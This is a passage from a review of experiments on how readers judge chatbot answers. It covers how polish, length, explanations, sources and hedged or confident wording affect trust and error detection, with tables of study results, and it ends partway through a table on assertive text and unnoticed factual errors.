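When participants rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The claim was true, and ChatGPT's own explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Readers can catch such errors without outside knowledge, as with the Brazilian population figures earlier. Errors in a single fact are harder to catch. The baseball manager Joe Torre ranked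 fifth in career wins, but when ChatGPT had to defend the claim that he ranked third, it repeated the error and misled some participants.

These results don't isolate the effect of polish either. Wikipedia passages are also well written, but on the claims where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read only the passages got 54% right, compared with 35% for people who read ChatGPT's explanation. One difference is that ChatGPT gave a verdict and argued for it, while the passages left readers to reach their own. When people saw fluent arguments for both sides and had to weigh them, their accuracy on those claims rose from 35% to 56%, but it fell from 87% to 73% on the claims where the single explanation had been right.

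### Medical answers and answers from search

Lay readers can't test medical advice as easily as they can test code. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered the same questions, and four physicians judged whether each of its answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). The researchers then chose 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy answers from GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy ones. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten of these answers without being told the source.

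In a study by Shekar and colleagues, participants called 95% of the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their trust ratings followed the same order (4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5). The differences between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' were not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that people trust inaccurate medical advice from a model about as much as a doctor's.

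This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an answer could be in the "low accuracy" group without being wrong. One "yes" and three "maybes" from the physicians put an answer in that group, so a participant who thought it valid had not clearly made a mistake. The doctors' answers were not a perfect standard either. Six other physicians, who did not know who had written each answer, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors. Comparing the two groups of GPT-3 answers is more telling. The physicians judged the two groups markedly differently, but the rate at which lay readers thought an answer valid differed by only 8 points.

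Polish probably helped GPT-3 in this study. Shekar and colleagues argue that writing style can't explain the results, since the answers did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading ease. But their measure of reading ease uses only word and sentence length, so it misses typing errors. A doctor's answer on how to tape an athlete's fingers has several typing errors and an unclosed bracket, while GPT-3's answer to the same question has none. Participants also found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors' (4.58 for high-accuracy and 4.48 for low-accuracy answers, against 3.97).

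A more recent experiment tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. In September 2025, Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 online workers pairs of answers and asked which they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages that covered the question well. The other drew on passages that were only partly relevant, or only on what the model had learned in training. Participants chose the better-sourced answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. The other 216 were not all votes for the weaker answer, because the five-point scale let participants express no preference.

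Participants often commented that they had chosen the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Specific examples also raised trust, whether or not they were factual. The researchers then showed the same pairs with accurate notes on each answer, such as a warning that one had no traceable source. With these notes, participants still chose the better answer in only 165 of 300 comparisons (55%).

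"Better" here refers to an answer's sources and coverage. An answer from the model's memory can be entirely correct, so some participants may have been right to trust it. Six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the comparisons, so the figures largely reflect the habits of a few people. Still, the comments fit the findings of *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), in which evaluators scored model answers over three rounds. The evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were not credible or relevant, and missed factual errors in the process.

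### Changing only the polish

The answers in all these studies differed in content as well as in style. To isolate the effect of style, researchers could add typing errors to a chatbot answer or remove its headings, keep every claim in it, and ask readers how likely it is to be right. Reber and Schwarz did something similar with single sentences by changing the colour of the letters, and the effect on belief was small.

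Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came close to such a test with chatbot answers. They had GPT-4 write several versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some had factual errors, and others had no factual errors but read as if written by someone still learning English. One question asked how to deal with stress, and the version with major factual errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The researchers checked the versions by hand and edited them where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

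They then showed pairs of versions to 377 online workers, who chose the better answer or declared a tie. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If version A has rating R_A and version B has rating R_B, the expected score of A against B, with a tie counting as half a win, is

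$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

These are the ratings for the versions of about 100 words:

| Version | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |

The online workers penalised bad grammar slightly more than several major factual errors. Their ratings imply that the correct version would score 61% against the ungrammatical one and 59% against the one with major errors. The experts penalised major errors much more heavily, and by their ratings the correct version would score 58% against the ungrammatical one and 83% against the one with major errors. Wu and Aji conclude that judges favour answers with factual errors over those with grammatical ones,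 but the experts did so only when the answer had a single minor factual error.

The wording of the task limits what follows from this, because people were asked to choose the better answer, and bad grammar is a fair reason to think an answer worse even if all its claims are true. The answers also differed in content, because GPT-4 wrote each version separately. In the answers about stress, the correct version mentions a support system of friends and family, while the ungrammatical one advises readers to avoid caffeine and alcohol. The choices were also noisy, with agreement between the workers and the experts at 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more secure finding is that the online workers marked answers down only a little for glaring factual errors. Tone may add to this problem, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that the assertiveness of a model's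 text affects how people mark its errors.

Editing by a language model can improve the writing while keeping most of the substance. *LLM or Human?* (2026) asked participants to choose among research abstracts written by people, edited by a language model or written entirely by a model. The edited version was preferred by 45%, and each of the others by 27% to 28%. But this preference came from participants who were told how each abstract was produced, 55% of whom chose the edited one. Participants who had to guess showed no significant preference. The study measured only preference, so it doesn't show whether editing changed how accurate the abstracts seemed.

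*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,293 contests on Compar:IA, a French website where people put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after accounting for length, other formatting and which models were competing. Readability added little, and sentence length had no significant effect. When the analysis left out the identity of the models, the estimated effects of style were larger, and longer sentences appeared to raise the odds of winning by 24%. Stronger models may write in a certain style, so part of the apparent reward for style may be a reward for better answers. Voters also had no answer key, and a vote can reflect convenience as much as belief, since bold text makes a reply easier to scan.

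## Do longer answers seem more accurate?

Researchers can vary length more easily than polish, because they can ask a model to defend the same answer in more or fewer words. Steyvers and colleagues did this in their second experiment, with 179 new participants and the same three models as before. Each participant again rated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. This time the explanations came in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths.

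The researchers produced the long texts by giving the models no instruction about length, and the short ones by telling the models to use as few words as possible. For the bare texts, they removed the reasons and left a single sentence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

| Median length in words | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 115 | 64 | 95 |
| Short | 34 | 24 | 24 |
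| Bare | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The models chose their answers before writing any of this text, and each question appeared about equally often in every style. Long answers were therefore right about as often as short ones, so length was not a useful cue to accuracy in this experiment.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be right than answers with short ones, and answers with short explanations as more likely to be right than answers with none. They report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, where a Bayes factor is the number of times more likely the data are if a difference exists than if it doesn't. It was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short against none, and researchers usually call anything above 10 strong evidence. Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence is that length mattered, not how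 many points it added to the ratings.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC of participants' ratings was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did. Each person saw only about 13 answers of each length, so individual AUCs are very rough, but the average covers 179 people.

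Both values are lower than in the first experiment, where people read the models' ordinary explanations. This is probably because the researchers paired each question with every level of confidence, regardless of the model's actual confidence. "I am not sure" therefore appeared on right answers as well as wrong ones, and participants who took it seriously changed their ratings for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

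Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. Their design can't quite establish this, because the models wrote the long and short texts separately and the content differs. For the question about the colliding carts, the short, confident explanation wrongly says that collisions conserve velocity, when they conserve momentum. The long version avoids this error, points out that the carts stick together and rules out some of the other options. Readers who found the long version more convincing may have been judging its reasoning rather than its length.

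That doesn't justify the higher ratings, because the models produced extra reasons for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. Neither the number of words nor the number of reasons was much help in judging accuracy, whichever one participants responded to.

### Any explanation, or more words?

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether answers seem more accurate when a bare answer is given a short explanation, and when a short explanation is made longer. The evidence was stronger for the first change, which adds reasons, than for the second, which adds text to reasons already given.

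The main experiment by Kim and colleagues tests only the first step, but in more detail and with content controlled more carefully. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The questions came from two children's books of odd facts. The researchers kept only the 12 questions that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants got right.

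With each question, participants saw a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system that the researchers described as similar to ChatGPT. The reply was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right exactly half the time, but participants did not know this and never learned whether an answer was correct.

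ChatGPT-4o wrote the explanations, each a single paragraph of up to 180 words. The researchers made the replies without explanations by deleting everything after the opening sentence, so the answer itself stayed the same. The sources were web pages found by Perplexity AI, a search engine built on a language model.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Wanted to ask a follow-up (right answer) | Wanted to ask a follow-up (wrong answer) |
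|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

An explanation without sources raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between these two increases. People agreed with wrong answers more than right ones even when they saw no explanation, because the researchers had chosen questions on which most people's first guess is wrong.

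Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Participants' confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

An explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2% when the answer was right, and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong. Participants could type a question but never saw a reply, so this measures only the wish to ask. A good explanation should leave people with fewer questions, but when the answer was wrong, a question might have exposed the error. The confident advisers in the weight-guessing experiment had a similar effect, as people paid less often to find out whether they had been right.

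Some of the effect may be a penalty for missing explanations rather than a reward for length. In comments, 28 participants said they went against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one called one-sentence answers incomplete. In both this experiment and the one by Steyvers and colleagues, everyone saw replies with and without explanations, which probably made the bare ones look worse by comparison. People used to one-line answers might mind them less.

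Explanations still helped people slightly overall. Participants ended up with the correct answer 47.7% of the time when Theta's answer came with an explanation and 44.5% of the time when it didn't. The benefit would be larger with a more accurate chatbot. The second column below shows Kim and colleagues' results reweighted for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would respond to each kind of reply as they did in the experiment.

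| What participants saw | Correct in the end, Theta right 50% of the time | Correct in the end, chatbot right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations help people who would otherwise reject good advice. But when the answer was wrong, explanations lowered the share of people who avoided the error from 21.8% to 17.2%.

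### Sources and contradictions

Sources did more than explanations to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On their own, sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones only when replies included sources. Sources also made people more likely to want to ask more about a wrong answer than a right one (47.1% against 34.4%).

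Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers again, from 68.2% to 76.9%. Based on this experiment's figures, people would get more correct answers with sources alone if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources plus an explanation if it is right more often than that.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, but that was higher than the 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and the 19.5% for people who had none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful.

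The links in this experiment may also have been better than the ones people find elsewhere. Kim and colleagues checked that all of them were real and relevant, and found that they tended to be accurate. They cite other research in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so poor sources could raise trust without helping readers catch mistakes.

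Contradictions within an explanation made people more sceptical. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was for the answer about Brazil's population, and another stated that skin contains more water than lungs but then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time and with the other explained wrong answers 83.3% of the time. For wrong answers with no explanation, the figure was about 73%.

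Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than planting them, so the three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways. If the contradictions did cause the difference, at least some readers were checking the content and not just noticing that an explanation was there. But about 70% of the time, people still accepted an answer that its explanation contradicted.

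### Results that don't fit

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, did not find that readers accept more answers as the text gets longer, as they should if they simply trusted longer text more. The researchers gave 24 working professionals 15 problems adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One problem asked whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. For each problem, participants read a step-by-step analysis and conclusion from GPT-5 and judged whether the response was correct.

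Eight of the responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error into the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so these responses contradicted themselves, much like the three in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words. The researchers sorted them into three equal-sized groups by length and estimated how often people judged each kind correctly. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

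| Length of response | Wrong responses that people rejected | Right responses that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People accepted about 75% of the short wrong responses, 46% of the medium ones and 69% of the long ones. They were no more likely to accept long wrong responses than short ones, and medium length seemed to help them notice errors. Friedman and colleagues had predicted an advantage for medium length because earlier research found that students learned more with moderate AI help in taking notes than with extensive help.

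Still, this is weak evidence for a best length. Splitting seven wrong responses three ways leaves two or three in each group, so one easily spotted error could have produced the advantage. The confidence intervals for short and medium responses overlap. The researchers also based the boundaries between groups on the lengths GPT-5 happened to produce, and GPT-5 wrote more about some problems than others, which ties length to the problem. Friedman and colleagues recommend a follow-up with responses of, for example, 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

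The experiment shows that people can miss a planted contradiction in a response of any length. Participants rejected clearly fewer than half of the wrong responses that were short or long, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some did notice the contradiction, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine but there was "a switch at the end".

A larger experiment also found no benefit from length, though it was not designed to test for one. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on the budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Participants first read a recommendation from experts and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and rated their confidence again.

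The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but the researchers varied its tone (warm or neutral) and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Tailoring lengthened the answers from roughly 98 words to 119 and made them easier to read. In the neutral tone, the longer, tailored answers were less persuasive, lowering confidence in the experts by 4.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the shorter answers. When the researchers added length and reading ease to their statistical model, neither predicted how far people's confidence moved.

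This is weak evidence against an effect of length. Yazan and colleagues did not vary length independently of tailoring, and answers within each condition differed by only a few words, so an effect of length would have been hard to detect. They also measured confidence in the experts on a question with no right answer, not the perceived accuracy of a factual reply.

The kind of extra text may matter too. About half of the 21 additional words referred to the participant's background, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that this material, which was irrelevant to the budget, may have diluted the arguments. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the additional words gave further reasons for the answer. Both results would make sense if readers are impressed by more support for a claim rather than by length alone.

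That explanation can't account for every earlier result. The longer interviews about environmental preservation persuaded less informed students more than the shorter ones did, and the padded peer reviews scored higher, although the extra words added essentially no information. But people wrote or edited those texts, and the readers judged a speaker's case or a review's quality. An equivalent test with chatbots would show some people an answer in 50 words and others the same answer, with the same reasons, in 150 words, then ask everyone how likely the answer is to be right.

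### Does length predict a right answer?

The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues can't show whether length is a valid cue in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how long the answers were. The relevant evidence is how long models' answers are when nobody sets their length.

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested 34 models, from very small ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered every question twice, first with only the question and then with the question plus a report of relevant evidence that a separate program had compiled from a radiology reference work.

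When the models were given only the question, the median right answer was 280 tokens long and the median wrong answer was 256. This difference was small but statistically significant because there were so many answers (5,746, from 34 models on 169 questions). When the models were also given the report, the medians were 660 tokens for right answers and 668 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

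The researchers measured the strength of the link with Cliff's delta, written δ. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. Delta is the chance that the right one is longer minus the chance that the wrong one is longer. It converts directly into the AUC that a reader would get by rating answers on length alone:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 + \delta}{2}$$

The delta of 0.04 for answers without the report gives an AUC of 0.52, and the delta of −0.004 for answers with it gives 0.498. Both are about what guessing would give, and well below the AUC of model confidence in the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

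With an AUC of 0.52, an answer's length should barely change a reader's estimate of whether it is right. If the lengths of right and wrong answers both follow a bell curve (on some suitable scale) and differ only slightly in their average, about 51% of right answers and 49% of wrong ones are longer than the midpoint between the two averages. The models answered 74% of the questions correctly without the report, so by Bayes' rule, learning only that an answer is longer than the midpoint raises its chance of being right from 74% to 75%.

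With the report, the models wrote answers more than twice as long and were more accurate, getting 81% of the questions right. But the evidence in the report is the obvious cause of the improvement, and within that set of answers the longer ones were no more accurate. Someone who noticed that a chatbot became wordier and more accurate when it could search for information might wrongly conclude that length itself is a sign of accuracy.

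Farajiamiri and colleagues pooled all 34 models, whose accuracy without the report ranged from 37% to 88%. Pooling could hide a link between length and accuracy within a single model, or create one if the better models also wrote more. Someone who uses only one chatbot needs to know whether its longer answers are more accurate, and the pooled figures don't show this directly.

Other research suggests that length can even be a bad sign. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) reports that all four models it tested were more uncertain when they wrote longer responses, with a sharp rise in uncertainty at around three tokens. The tasks evidently called for answers of a word or two. When a model was uncertain, no informative first word had a high probability, and the model tended to begin with something safe, such as repeating the question. That kind of opening usually can't end a sentence, so the response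 continued.

This finding is about uncertainty, not correctness, and a pattern found in answers of a few words may not hold for paragraphs. The 280-token answers about radiology, for instance, do not show it.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) examined models on GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems, and found that incorrect responses were generally much longer than correct ones. When the researchers trained models to prefer shorter responses, average length fell by about 30% to 60%, mostly because the incorrect responses became shorter. Accuracy fluctuated but did not decline significantly, which means that much of the original length had contributed little to getting the answers right.

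Difficulty probably explains part of the link between length and errors, since a hard problem takes more steps and so has more places to go wrong. Length can still be a warning sign even if writing more doesn't cause the errors. On a mixed set of problems like these, a reader who rated longer solutions higher would probably do worse than chance at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones (an AUC below 0.5). Length is harder to use as a warning on a single problem, because a reader who doesn't know how to solve it also doesn't know how long a correct solution should be.

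## Do a sure tone and first-person hedges change how far people rely on an answer?

Length and detail are indirect signs of expertise, but a chatbot's answer can also state directly how reliable it is, with phrases from "I'm certain" to "I'm not sure, but". Researchers have tested whether readers act on such wording, mostly by changing the opening words of an answer and counting how many people still follow it.

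### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a preregistered experiment on hedges, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. (The same lead researcher later ran the experiment with the fictional system Theta.) In September 2023, 404 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer unaided. They could use any source, including search engines.

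One group of 114 worked without AI. The other three groups also saw replies from "AI system A", a fictional search engine built on a language model. The researchers took the eight replies almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of them were wrong.

For 104 people, every reply opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For 92 people, half of the replies opened instead with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the remaining 94, half of the replies opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose the hedged replies at random, so a hedge was as likely on a right reply as on a wrong one.

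| | Plain replies | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Searched the internet themselves | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
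| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system's answers by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9, both statistically significant changes. People who did their own research without AI gave the same answer as the system 58.4% of the time. Replies without hedges raised agreement about 22 points above that level, and first-person hedges removed roughly a quarter of the increase. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement by 3 points and raised accuracy by 4, but neither change was significant. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between questions, so they don't add up exactly.

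People without AI were the most accurate and the fastest, partly because the system was right only half the time. A current chatbot would be right far more often on most questions. The researchers also excluded 252 of the 656 people who finished the experiment, under rules set in advance to catch bots and careless workers, so the results describe fairly attentive people.

Ratings of how human the system seemed hardly differed between the groups (3.07 for plain replies, 3.00 for first-person hedges and 3.13 for impersonal ones), although Kim and colleagues had worried that first-person wording would make it seem more human and so raise trust. The groups also did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they found the system or how confident they felt in their own final answers.

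### Are first-person hedges stronger than impersonal ones?

The table doesn't show that hedges work only in the first person. A non-significant result means only that chance could explain the data, so there could still be an effect. Researchers have to compare the two hedges directly to show that one works better than the other.

If each difference between two groups has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 3 points, a difference must be about 6 points to be significant. Agreement dropped 6.1 points with first-person hedges, which would be significant, and 3.3 points with impersonal hedges, which would not. The gap between the two hedges is only 2.8 points, so it would not be significant either. Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly and found a significant difference on only one measure, the wish to use the system.

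Another comparison reverses the order. Each person in the two hedged groups saw both hedged and unhedged replies, so the researchers could compare each group with itself. In the impersonal group, agreement fell significantly, from 84.7% of unhedged replies to 70.9% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. Confidence in the system's answer fell significantly in both groups, from 3.95 to 3.65 with impersonal hedges and from 3.88 to 3.44 with first-person ones. People's confidence in their own final answer also fell significantly, from 4.36 to 4.18 with impersonal hedges and from 4.42 to 4.26 with first-person ones.

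The gain in accuracy from first-person hedges is also hard to interpret, because most of it appeared even on replies without a hedge. People in the group that saw these hedges were right 75.7% of the time when the reply had one and 73.6% when it didn't, a small difference that could be due to chance. People who saw only plain replies were right 63.9% of the time. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some replies may have made people more careful with all of them. The group may also have happened to include more careful people, but this is less likely because the difference between the groups was significant at the 1% level.

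### Why "I'm not sure" might differ from "it's not clear"

Psychologists disagree about what the pronoun in a hedge such as "I am uncertain" conveys, and nearly all of their evidence comes from human speakers. In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished internal uncertainty, which comes from a person's lack of knowledge, from external uncertainty, which comes from the world. Being unsure of the height of the Eiffel Tower is internal uncertainty, while uncertainty about the result of a horse race is at least partly external. *“I am uncertain” vs “It is uncertain”* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017) builds on this distinction and treats the pronoun as a marker of where the uncertainty comes from.

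On this account, "I'm not sure" suggests that the system lacks knowledge someone else may have, so looking the answer up should help. "It's not clear" suggests that the facts themselves are unsettled, so a search might not settle them and the reader has less reason to blame the system.

Kim and colleagues have some evidence that readers make this distinction. They asked participants when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% (about 19 people) pointed to limitations of the system itself, compared with 7.4% (about 7 people) in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often cited conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% compared with 41.3%). A simple test on these counts suggests that the first difference is probably real (chance would produce one that large about 1% of the time) and that the second could easily be luck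 (about 16%). These answers show how people interpreted the hedges, but not whether the interpretation changed what they did.

Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen offer a different account, in which "I" signals a personal opinion and "it" an objective judgment. As Juanchich and colleagues report, people in one of their tests rated sentences such as "I am 80% sure" as more subjective than ones such as "It is 80% sure". This could explain why a first-person hedge weakens an answer more, because an opinion carries less weight than a finding. But the account also implies that "I am certain" should persuade less than "It is certain".

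Kim and colleagues favour a third possibility, that people pay more attention to first-person messages. That would strengthen a warning, but it would also strengthen an unjustified "I'm certain", so the researchers caution against first-person expressions of confidence. This explanation fits poorly with the marketing research on which they based their wording. In that research, Demi Oba and Jonah Berger found that hedges such as "I feel like" are more persuasive than ones such as "It feels like". If that held for chatbots, a first-person hedge should reduce agreement less than an impersonal one, not more.

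The first-person and impersonal hedges in the medical experiment also differ in more than the pronoun. Some of the first-person hedges include "I would guess", which may convey a lower probability than "it seems like", the phrase used in every impersonal hedge. Readers could have responded to how strong the doubt was rather than whose it was.

Juanchich and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier studies of human speakers, many of which changed the pronoun and the probability together. Their experiments use only phrases built on "certain", such as "I am uncertain" and "It is uncertain". Listeners judged experts who used "I" more knowledgeable than experts who used "it", but the result was the opposite for lay speakers. "I'm not sure" in a chatbot's answer may therefore damage its credibility less if the reader sees the chatbot as an expert. Participants in the medical experiment wanted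 to use the system less, which fits better with their seeing it as a lay speaker, but nobody asked them how they saw it.

Earlier evidence on human speakers is similarly mixed. Erik Løhre and Karl Teigen asked people how certain a forecast had to be to justify advising a patient to take a new treatment. The threshold was about 69% for first-person forecasts and 60% for impersonal ones, which suggests that people give less weight to forecasts such as "I am 60% certain". Fox and Bertram Malle found that 60–70% of people preferred a house whose earthquake risk an expert had described in the first person. In another of their studies, most people preferred first-person advice from a professor but impersonal advice from an undergraduate.

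Gaertig and Simmons's research on human advisers, described earlier, best fits the distinction between internal and external uncertainty. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave the probability of an event. A direct test with chatbots would compare answers that differ only in whether they say "I am uncertain" or "It is uncertain", and count how often people follow each one.

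### Does sounding sure add anything?

The medical experiment compared hedged replies with plain ones but included none that claimed certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested the whole range from doubt to certainty. They showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, such as Palau, along with only the beginning of an answer from an AI agent called Marvin, for example "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up themselves later. Each person did this 106 times with different openings, adapted from the phrases that GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models used most often when asked to express certainty or doubt.

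Nobody saw the name of a capital, so the opening words were almost the only thing to go on. These are some of the results:

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| It is not clear, maybe it's | 8% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
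| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |
| I know it's | 100% |

On average, people relied on 89.4% of answers that claimed certainty, 86.3% of plain answers (such as "The answer is...") and 9.5% of answers that expressed doubt. Compared with a plain answer, claiming certainty raised reliance by only 3 percentage points, while expressing doubt lowered it by 77. Readers treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested seldom hedged unless prompted to.

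The task exaggerates the effect of hedges, because in practice readers see the answer and its explanation along with the hedge, and looking something up takes time, which it did not for participants here. But the wording can still affect readers who can judge the reasons given. In the medical experiment, where people saw full replies, hedges lowered agreement by 6 to 14 points within a group. In the experiment with nine styles of explanation, Steyvers and colleagues found that perceived accuracy varied with whether the explanation was worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

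Zhou and colleagues also found little sign that the pronoun matters. Reliance was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 8% for "It is not clear, maybe it's". It was 96% for "I am certain it's" and 92% for "It is certain it's". Each gap is a difference of one person. With so few people and results so close to 0% and 100%, the experiment could not have detected a modest difference.

The researchers then ran a longer version of the game with three new groups of 25 people. Each person played 50 rounds, saw Marvin's complete answer and found out after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point and looking the answer up scored nothing. Marvin was right half the time.

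In the first group, Marvin's right answers always sounded sure and the wrong ones always sounded unsure. At first, people relied on 94% of the sure answers and 7% of the unsure ones. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%. They chose well in 97% of all rounds.

In the second group, five of the answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong but sounded sure, and people relied on such answers 73% of the time. Over the remaining 30 rounds, when confidence again matched accuracy perfectly, they chose well only 86% of the time. In the third group, five right answers in the first 20 rounds sounded unsure, which led people to choose worse at the time, but afterwards they chose well in 98% of rounds.

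People thus recovered quickly from needless hedges but slowly from false assurance. The scoring may explain part of this, since participants lost a point for trusting a false "I'm sure" but only missed out on one for looking up an answer that turned out to be right. To screen out careless participants, the researchers also removed the 20% who performed worst, which makes all three groups look more skilled than they were. Still, the second group's difficulty suggests that a chatbot with a record of confident errors would gain less from becoming more candid later.

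### Assertive text and unnoticed errors

A sure tone can also influence people whose job is to look for mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some texts, they added instructions that readers couldn't see, including one to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively".

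Online workers then marked each text for several kinds of error, including factual errors, which they were supposed to check on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding texts in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Online workers | Researchers |
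|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

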